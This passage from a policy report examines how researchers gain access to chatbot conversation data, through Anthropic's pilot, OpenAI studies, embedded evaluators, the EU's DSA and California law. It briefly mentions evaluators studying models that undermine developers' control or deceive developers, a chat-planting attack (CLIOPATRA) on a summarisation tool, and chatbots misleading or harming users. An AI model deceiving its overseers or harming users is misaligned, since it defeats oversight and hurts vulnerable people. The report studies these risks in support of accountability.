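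Public complaints can add to that list. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh, used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It identified about 575,000 that described harm from AI or fear of it. Around 8,500 expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion, a harm missing from every expert list of AI risks that the researchers reviewed. Surges in these posts were visible within days after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and after it retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026.

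Reddit posts can also describe harm to people who never used the chatbot, and worries its users would not mention to it. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and in a check of 100 posts, about 30% of those the AI model had selected did not describe an AI harm. Researchers can use a surge in posts to decide where to look, but not to estimate how many people are affected.

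The lists also reflect what researchers choose to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six US universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down harm from their own products. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the universities' low share, since they had no chatbot to protect. Their lack of access to usage data is a plausible reason.

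## Company programs that let outsiders in, 2025–2026

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened some of their usage data to selected outsiders. At first, academics joined studies that OpenAI staff helped design and write, and in 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups choose their own research questions. Both companies have since brought safety assessors into their offices, but those assessors mainly study how the companies train, test and monitor their models.

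### OpenAI's studies with MIT and Harvard

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of how ChatGPT affects users emotionally. In one, OpenAI ran software over more than three million conversations to find signs of loneliness, dependence and similar states, without anyone reading the text. It also surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

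MIT researchers ran the second study, a randomized trial, with OpenAI after an IRB approved it. They asked 981 volunteers to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and split them into nine groups of about 109 people. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever its members liked. The volunteers exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, about 11 per person per day.

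Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Volunteers who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, though they tended to be less dependent. In all nine groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers did not control how much time people spent, so lonely people may have chatted more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT leaves people lonelier than not using it.

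Only OpenAI could repeat the analysis of three million conversations, because it requires the company's logs, but another university could repeat the trial with new volunteers. The project also gave outsiders its detection software, which Steven Adler later ran on Allan Brooks's transcript.

In September 2025, OpenAI staff and academics, including Harvard College dean David Deming, published the working paper *How People Use ChatGPT*. Harvard's IRB approved the study even though Deming and his colleagues saw only results. Cornell's board did not review the Facebook experiment because Cornell's researchers also saw only results. Harvard's approval shows that a university can review such work even when its own staff never handle the data.

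Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* describes how researchers analyzed about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed identifying details, AI models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, and the researchers saw only the categories. They linked usage to people's jobs through a data clean room, where an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned totals.

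By the end of the period, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53%, and only 4.2% were about programming. In about 11%, users expressed feelings or role-played without wanting information or a finished task. That category is too broad for the professor who wants to study self-harm, because it combines real despair with fantasy stories. It also describes only what users wanted, not how ChatGPT replied.

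An IRB considers the risks to the people in a study, not whether software has sorted their messages correctly, and outsiders can't check the sorting without the messages. The outside co-authors also worked with people who had a stake in the paper. The institute lists three of the seven authors as OpenAI employees, and a fourth, Aaron Chatterji of Duke University, was then the company's chief economist.

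### How Anthropic's pilot worked

On August 26, 2026, Anthropic announced what it believes are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. It had invited Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic already knew all three groups and chose them partly for expertise it lacked.

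The partnerships began in February. Each group wrote a research proposal and a list of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped the researchers adapt these questions for Anthropic Insights. Anthropic says it also checked the proposals for legal risk but did not steer them toward flattering results.

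The researchers then tested their questions on WildChat, the public dataset, where they could check Claude's answers against the conversations. They could revise the questions once more before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them. Anthropic then ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai chats, while METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic chose METR's period to include the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare usage before and after it.

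Anthropic limited METR's sample to people on free or individual paid plans who had agreed to let the company train on their data. It excluded business customers and developers who use Claude through the API, so METR's results may not apply to programmers whose employers provide Claude Code.

Anthropic's staff read the description of every group of conversations before releasing the results to the researchers. They removed or edited 1.8% of the groups for METR, 1.9% for Stanford and 3.3% for Oxford. These groups contained between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. The staff left most descriptions of misuse in place but cut those that showed how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and they told the researchers why. The cuts are a reasonable way to avoid spreading these methods, but a researcher studying whether the safeguards work would miss some of the most useful evidence.

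The Oxford figure leaves out one question. Anthropic withheld all the results for that question because its staff strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. The staff may well have been right, but the Oxford researchers couldn't read the chats to check.

The researchers had about 60 days to analyze their results and send Anthropic a draft. The contracts let the company object on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. They also allowed the researchers to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. Accuracy is the ground a company could most easily apply too broadly, since it might call an unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. In the pilot, Anthropic cited accuracy to request corrections to how the drafts described its tool.

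Anthropic paid for all the runs on Claude data and, where necessary, for the tests on WildChat. Computing was probably a small part of the cost. At the tool's 2024 price, a standard run on 250,000 conversations would have cost about $120, or more with a longer list of questions. The reviews took far more effort, and Anthropic called the pilot slow and resource intensive.

Those reviews also limited the research. Anthropic's staff typically refine their questions over several weeks by looking at results from real Claude data. The outside teams couldn't do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to rely on WildChat, whose users write more fiction and casual chat than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

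The professor would have faced this problem too. WildChat contains few long conversations about self-harm, so she could learn little from it about whether her questions worked. If one Claude conversation in 1,000 mentioned self-harm, a sample of 250,000 would include about 250. That is enough to estimate how often Claude suggests outside help, but the tool might withhold results for smaller groups, such as people who brought up self-harm again after Claude changed the subject.

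An IRB would probably have been her smallest obstacle. Anthropic's account of the pilot describes legal and privacy reviews but does not mention an ethics board. Researchers who receive only totals and general descriptions probably do not obtain identifiable private information, so their work would probably not involve human subjects under the Common Rule.

### What the three groups found

The Stanford researchers studied how people divide work with Claude. They found that users handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. Users were most likely to bring them to Claude when seeking professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude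 assisted. Disagreements and misunderstandings were common but often useful, because they led people to explain what they wanted.

These percentages depend on what Claude classifies as consequential, and the 2024 accuracy tests did not cover that classification. A broad reading of "affects other people" could put an ordinary work email in the same category as a will.

In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Claude's behavior may have caused these reactions, but a cheerful user could also draw a warmer reply. The method may also exaggerate the link, since Claude rated both sides of each conversation and its rating of one side could influence its rating of the other. Oxford also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were correlated much as they are when people browse the web.

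To find out how much time Claude Code saves, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared that estimate with the time the task actually took. According to METR's preliminary results, newer models save substantially more time than older ones. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. This is a useful check, but it can't rule out a consistent error. If every estimate were twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated savings would still be far too high.

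Anthropic's economists had been working on a similar question, so readers will eventually be able to compare outside and internal analyses. At the time of the announcement, only Stanford had finished its report.

On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, Anthropic published the exact results that each research team had received. Outsiders can therefore check the researchers' calculations or interpret the groups of conversations differently, but they can't check whether Claude sorted the conversations correctly. Even Anthropic might be unable to repeat a study exactly, because it deletes some chats and the groupings vary from run to run.

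### The dispute over the privacy audit

The specialists at Imperial College London identified no users from the pilot's results. How reassuring this is depends on the kind of attacker they assumed in their test.

Anthropic based its attacker on the "motivated intruder" in guidance from Britain's data protection regulator. This intruder is a competent person who will consult any public source, and Anthropic assumed that the attacker also had the best available AI models, knew how Anthropic Insights worked and had read everything published about the study. The specialists received $1,000 in Claude credits and could ask for more. They would have succeeded if they had linked a named person to a conversation, worked out something sensitive about an identifiable person or a small group, or exposed an organization's secret plans.

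The audit was a demanding test of whether a stranger could learn anything private from the published files. Annamalai and colleagues object that it didn't consider an outside researcher who planted chats. In the CLIOPATRA attack, the attacker plants chats that resemble the target's before the files are published, so that the tool groups them together and reveals details from the target's chat in its description of the group.

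Anthropic separately considered an outsider who plants chats and a dishonest researcher. It thought that the outsider would fail, partly because they wouldn't know about the study in advance, and that the researcher could do little harm, because Anthropic runs the tool and reviews the questions. A dishonest researcher who also planted chats would know the question and might guess the dates, but the chats would still have to be sampled and get past the review.

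Sampling is a stronger defense than the dispute suggests. Suppose users had 250 million conversations during the study period and Anthropic sampled 250,000, or one in 1,000. The target's own chat would have a one in 1,000 chance of being sampled, however many chats the attacker planted. If a group needed at least 50 conversations, the attacker would also have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, though Annamalai and colleagues respond that malicious actors reportedly already send Claude conversations in such numbers.

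An attack on one particular person would therefore almost always fail in a study the size of the pilot. The attacker's odds would improve if Anthropic sampled a larger share of conversations, as a search for rare harms requires. Annamalai and colleagues also reasonably argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems likely today. Anthropic could test such an attack by planting its own chats during a future study and asking the specialists to exploit them.

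### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. It started with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it.

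On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove some kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

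METR's first report after the announcement shows how much such cuts can remove. Over 11 weeks from August to October, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that METR reviewed model performance, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

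METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing even though they can't evaluate it. Academics using Facebook's link data, by contrast, were not warned that half of the American users were missing.

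OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

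Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access starting in early December. Transluce staff can review selected tests of model behavior, along with transcripts from training and evaluation. OpenAI must approve each person and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It pays for computing and equipment but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

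Transluce itself says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz agreed but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He also quoted an unusual rule from Apollo's agreement, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

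None of these arrangements clearly gives assessors access to users' chats. OpenAI's list of what they may see includes model versions saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The training data may contain some users' chats, since OpenAI trains on them by default, but the assessors' job is to study models during training and internal use. Anthropic's arrangement may allow more, because its own risk teams have broad access and its right to redact customer data suggests METR could come across some. Apart from the pilot, METR's published work at Anthropic so far has not examined how the public uses Claude.

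The assessors might therefore find that a model deceives its developers, but they would be unlikely to notice that it had convinced someone like Brooks of a false discovery. They could do valuable work if the companies let them read chats. OpenAI's estimate that 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania depends on software that may often be wrong. An assessor who read the chats of 500 randomly chosen users from that group could estimate the share of false alarms to within about four percentage points. OpenAI already lets contractors read ChatGPT conversations to rate its replies, so it has a way of showing chats to people who aren't its employees.

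### How the programs compare

| Program | Who sets the question | Who draws the sample | Who sees users' raw text | Who can delay or cut publication | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's analysis of three million chats | OpenAI, with MIT | OpenAI | nobody; software classifies it | OpenAI, as an author | no |
| MIT's randomized trial | MIT and OpenAI | the researchers, from volunteers | the researchers can, with consent | the authors, who include OpenAI staff | yes, with new volunteers |
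| *How People Use ChatGPT* | OpenAI staff and academics | OpenAI | nobody on the research team | the authors, who include OpenAI staff | no |
| Anthropic's pilot | the outside groups | Anthropic | nobody involved in the study | Anthropic, on four grounds | only the analysis of published results |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, on risks and safety practices | no sample of chats announced | no access to chats announced | Anthropic can require narrow cuts but can't veto a report | no |
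| OpenAI's embedded assessors | each assessor, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | no sample of chats announced | no access to chats announced | OpenAI can request cuts and delays | no |

Anthropic's pilot gave outsiders the most freedom to choose what to ask about real users. They were less able to check the answers than MIT's researchers, who had recruited their own subjects and could ask them how they felt. The academics who worked with Meta on its 2020 election studies were similarly limited because they relied on Meta's staff to handle the raw data.

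A company also decides who takes part and whether a program continues. Anthropic has posted a form for researchers who want to use its tool, but it has not yet decided how many more studies it can support. If Anthropic turns a researcher down, no American law gives them a right to appeal.

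## Europe's legal right to platform data and its extension to ChatGPT

European law gives researchers a right to request data from large platforms, and companies can't simply refuse. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated them as "very large". The Commission added ChatGPT to the list on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must meet the additional duties by January 2027. Researchers have benefited little so far. Applications for non-public data opened in October 2025, and regulators had approved none by mid-September 2026.

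### Two routes to the data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts, and Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see. Under both, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list these risks, which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

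| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the application | the company | a national regulator |
| Affiliation | none required | a research organization, which can be a nonprofit that does scientific research |
| Duty to publish results free of charge | no | yes |
| In use since | 2023 | October 29, 2025 |

The second route opened later because it needed a delegated act, a regulation in which the Commission fills in the details of a law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, adopted in July 2025, gives examples of what researchers may request: what individual users saw, the results of A/B tests, and records of how a company moderates content. The Commission wrote the examples with social media and online shops in mind and did not mention chatbot conversations, but the list is open-ended.

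### From application to data

A researcher applies to each company separately through an online portal. Besides meeting the conditions above, she must describe the data she wants, explain why she needs that much of it for that long, and set out the privacy and security risks and how she will reduce them. If she could get similar data elsewhere, she must explain why it isn't suitable. Each company must publish a catalogue of its data, but applicants may also request data that isn't listed.

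A researcher can send her application for platform data to the DSA regulator in her own EU country or the one where the company has its EU base. The regulator in the company's country makes the decision, and the other only gives an opinion. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the decisions. It has 80 working days, or about four months, to approve the application or explain why it can't, and it can take longer if it gives reasons.

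If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets the date by which the company must provide the data and the conditions of access. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a guide for applicants, the company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on either of two grounds:

- It does not have access to the data.
- Giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

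A company's commercial interests can justify tighter conditions on data access but not an automatic refusal. If the company objects to a request, the regulator rules on the objection. If the company still disagrees, it can propose mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline. With mediation, a contested request could take more than seven months even if everyone meets the deadlines.

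For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers can analyze the data but can't copy it out. The company or a third party may run it. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, record what they do, and supply enough computing power for the project. The company can't restrict the researchers' analytical tools unless the reasoned request allows it. Vetted researchers could therefore work with raw data themselves, unlike Meta's academic partners in the 2020 election studies or the outside teams in Anthropic's pilot.

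The delegated act also weakens a common reason for refusing access, which is that privacy law forbids it. Once a company receives a reasoned request, it is legally obliged to hand over the personal data the request covers, and the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis for sharing personal data.

### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has so far enforced only the rules on public data. Researchers complained early about the companies' application forms. In *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA*, Correia de Carvalho (2024) found that Google accepted only researchers based in the EU, and that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn required a copy of the results before publication. The DSA contains neither condition.

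In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. A month later, Republicans in the US House of Representatives published the decision as evidence of European censorship. According to the decision, X had no process for assessing researchers' applications for the first five months after the data-access rule took effect, and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications, and it named only three employees who worked on them, all part-time.

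The decision also settled several points that apply to other companies. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that a company can't charge qualified researchers for public data, reject them for lacking an affiliation or living outside the EU, or use its terms of service to ban them from scraping. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that X had turned down, but these points come from the Commission's text. In the United States, X could still sue researchers for violating terms that ban scraping.

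X had until mid-April 2026 to present a plan for complying. The Commission had also preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok gave researchers inadequate access to public data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026), published in May 2026, lists only the fine on X and promises from the shopping site AliExpress as outcomes, so the cases against Meta and TikTok were apparently still open.

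### The first requests for non-public data

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by May 19, 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a September 16 conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller said that regulators question applicants over several rounds and had not yet approved anyone. She also called the companies' data catalogues superficial, which makes it harder to ask for the right data.

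AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first applications, asking Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that the summaries could deprive news sites of the visitors they depend on. Google says it has assessed this risk, but only Google has the traffic figures. Vermeulen and Lemoine, two specialists in platform law, wrote in early September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this work. Weller's statement twelve days later conflicts with their account. AlgorithmWatch had probably applied but not yet received any data.

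Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. The Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, because it failed five of the seven conditions.

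*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) lists the regulator's five objections. The regulator found that the two researchers had not proved their affiliation, independence or data security, had not justified the amount of data and the time frames, and had not explained well enough what they would publish. Both work full time at universities, but they had sent proof in a language that is not official in Ireland. None of the objections was about whether the project concerned a systemic risk, so the regulator seems to have accepted that it did. The application failed because of its documentation, and Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published guidance. They now advise treating an application as a legal filing by the university, with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff involved from the start.

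Applying for data this way is a much heavier burden than the form and short wait that an exempt study usually involves at an American university. It also favors institutions that can pay for it. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers need data to win a grant but need a grant to afford the application. Several of the team took part in meetings with platforms, where company representatives were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and the companies test them.

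Companies also have a reasonable complaint. *Who gets to see inside?* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that they fear "fishing expeditions", broad requests without a clear question. But researchers who must specify their data precisely can't easily look for a harm nobody has described yet. In early 2025, a researcher could have justified a request about suicide, a known risk, but would have struggled to justify one about users who believed they had made mathematical discoveries. Article 40 is therefore better suited to measuring known harms than to finding unexpected ones.

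### How ChatGPT became a search engine

When the EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, ChatGPT did not exist, and the law has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". After OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, lawyers argued that the chatbot met this definition. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) makes this argument, noting that the definition does not require a list of links.

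OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in October 2025 and later reported 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules.

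From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of ChatGPT, including those to minors and to users' mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits, publish a repository of the ads it shows and give researchers access to data. The Commission will supervise OpenAI together with the Irish regulator, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The designation doesn't cover Claude, so researchers couldn't use it to request the same data from Anthropic.

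Almost all chats are private, so researchers who want to study ordinary conversations need Article 40(4) rather than the route for public data. The public route might still protect researchers who scrape conversations that users have shared through public links, since the Commission told X that it can't ban qualified researchers from scraping.

### Does access cover ordinary chats?

Many ChatGPT conversations don't involve a web search. Suppose a user in Lyon asks for a crisis line's number, and ChatGPT looks it up. Later that night the user writes that nobody would miss them, and ChatGPT replies without searching. The second exchange matters more to a safety researcher, but it's unclear whether Article 40 covers it.

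On the narrow reading, access covers only ChatGPT's search function. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and the 159.1 million users who put it over the threshold are users of search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI could cite the precedent of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. The Verfassungsblog argument also separates ChatGPT's search function from its other features.

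The broad reading starts from Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Researchers can request data to study those same risks, so if the chat function is a related system, they can request data about ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for this reading. They add that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the Commission's announcement refers to powers to examine "any related system". However, those are the Commission's own investigative powers, and researchers do not necessarily have an equally wide right to data.

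The way people use ChatGPT supports the broad reading. Users type into one box, and a conversation can move in and out of search, so search and chat are harder to separate than Snapchat's public and private sides. A regulator could compromise by allowing access to any conversation that includes a search. This rule would be easy to apply, but it would skew the sample toward people looking for information and away from those who only want someone to talk to.

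Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question. OpenAI's first risk assessment may show which interpretation the company prefers, and a researcher's request for data could force the regulator to choose one.

### A request for chats about self-harm

The professor who wants 10,000 chats about self-harm could apply once the duties take effect, even from an American university. She would apply directly to the Irish regulator because she has no national regulator in the EU, and her application would have to address the transfer of personal data to the United States.

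She would cite the risk of serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being and, if she includes teenagers, the protection of minors. Her study must concern people in the EU. She could point to OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied to ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, that would be about 240,000 people. She could also cite Google's 2026 risk assessment. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Google added people's use of AI to think about suicide and self-harm to the risks it lists there.

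The researcher's question needs to be narrow enough to make clear which data she needs. She might ask how often ChatGPT encourages users with suicidal thoughts to seek help, and whether it does so less as a conversation gets longer. Earlier tests on donated chats suggest that ChatGPT's replies get worse in long conversations, but those chats came from a few users whom a chatbot had already harmed. The public datasets contain few chats about self-harm, mostly with outdated models, so she can explain to the regulator why other sources are not enough.

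A random sample of 2,000 relevant conversations would let her estimate the share with a suitable reply to within about two percentage points. To justify 10,000, she would need a further reason, such as comparing five versions of the model with 2,000 chats each. For each conversation she would request:

- the full text, with names and contact details removed
- the month, the model version and whether ChatGPT searched the web
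- whether the user is an adult or a minor, if OpenAI knows
- whether OpenAI's safety software flagged the conversation, and what it did next

She doesn't need account names, email addresses, exact times or the user's other conversations. Leaving those out strengthens the application, but she then can't study harm that builds up across many chats.

If OpenAI draws the sample from conversations its software flagged, a researcher will miss the cases the software missed. A random sample of all other chats would help little because so few of them concern self-harm. If the software scores each chat, the researcher could ask for several hundred that scored just below the flagging threshold and read those for missed cases.

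### What OpenAI could object

OpenAI could say that it doesn't have some of the data a researcher requests, for example because it deleted temporary chats or never ran its current safety software on older chats. The regulator would check whether the reason is sound and whether the gap is permanent. The researcher could still get the conversations OpenAI has kept.

OpenAI could argue that some transcripts pose a security risk because they show how users got around ChatGPT's safeguards. It could also claim that the settings of its safety software are trade secrets. Anthropic itself chose to remove similar details from its pilot, but the Irish regulator would decide whether OpenAI could do so. The regulator must consider how likely and severe the damage from disclosure would be, and whether a secure environment would prevent it.

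Users' privacy is not a separate ground for objecting, because the regulator must consider it before sending the request. OpenAI might argue that intimate chats are "confidential information", which would test the meaning of that phrase. A secure environment would again be the obvious answer. OpenAI's most effective argument may be that ordinary chats lie outside the designated service. That isn't one of the two grounds for an amendment either, but the company could raise it with the regulator or in court. It might also cite the Stored Communications Act as a reason not to share chats.

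### What the professor remains responsible for

Even with approval, privacy law would require the professor to name a legal basis for handling health data and show that she has assessed the risks to the people in the chats. The EU's data protection authorities have given her little specific help. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which their joint board, the EDPB, adopted in September, has chapters on advertising, minors and risk assessment but none on researchers' access.

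Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, doesn't let vetted researchers share the data with peer reviewers or reuse it for another project, and adding a colleague requires a new application. Other scientists would therefore have to trust a vetted researcher's reading of the chats unless they obtained access themselves. Her findings would be harder to check than findings from a public dataset, but she would at least be independent of OpenAI.

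The delegated act does not require ethics board approval. Her university would probably want to review the study, though it might qualify as exempt. The act also leaves some decisions to her. Quoting a striking message word for word could reveal its author to a friend who reads the paper, so she might paraphrase. If a recent chat suggested that someone was still in danger, she would have no way to contact the person. She could agree with OpenAI before the study starts on whom to alert and how quickly the company would act.

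## Reforms under discussion: duties for companies, access for researchers

Article 40 has no American counterpart. A researcher who wants Claude chats, or ChatGPT chats from users outside the EU, still needs the company's permission. Proposed reforms range from yearly statistics to a shared system that would answer researchers' questions without releasing any chats. California has passed laws on reporting and audits, but most of the other ideas are bills in Congress or papers that companies don't have to follow.

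### Published figures on use and harm

In August 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, proposed that AI companies publish statistics on how people use chatbots in high-risk areas such as health care and education. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) argued that lawmakers were regulating chatbots without knowing which of the harms they feared were happening. For example, after researchers found that chatbots often gave wrong answers about US elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions. That spared users some false information but also denied them correct answers. Without figures on how many people had asked Gemini about elections, nobody outside Google could judge which effect was larger.

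Under the proposal, companies would ask experts in each area which figures would be useful. A doctor might ask how often a chatbot tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance. Totals like these reveal little about any one user, so privacy is a minor concern. The bigger problem, Nicholas acknowledges, is that companies can describe their methods vaguely and use the reports to serve their own interests. Agreeing on the figures and definitions before anyone knows the results would make that harder.

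Companies have adopted part of this idea voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have all published studies of their users' chats since 2024, but each chooses its own topics and categories and can stop at any time. In December 2025, four US senators wrote to eight AI companies demanding more openness about the risks to users (*Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies*, Alabama Political Reporter, 2025), but the letters don't oblige the companies to publish anything.

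### California's reporting laws

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, does create such an obligation. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that this wording may also cover general-purpose assistants.

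The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. Each report must give the number of times the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may include "only the information listed". The office will publish the data.

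The number of referrals is hard to interpret. If a company reports 100,000 referrals one year and 200,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, its software may have become more sensitive, or it may have twice as many users. The law doesn't require the company to report how many users it has. A company that misses most suicidal users would also report fewer referrals than one that finds them all.

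An earlier draft of the bill would have produced better evidence. The July 2025 version required companies to count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers. That version also required regular outside audits with public summaries. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, and the final version omitted the audits and both counts. Counting how often the chatbot brought up suicide would have been especially useful because a count of referrals can't show whether a chatbot keeps returning to the subject, as ChatGPT did according to the Raine family's court filings.

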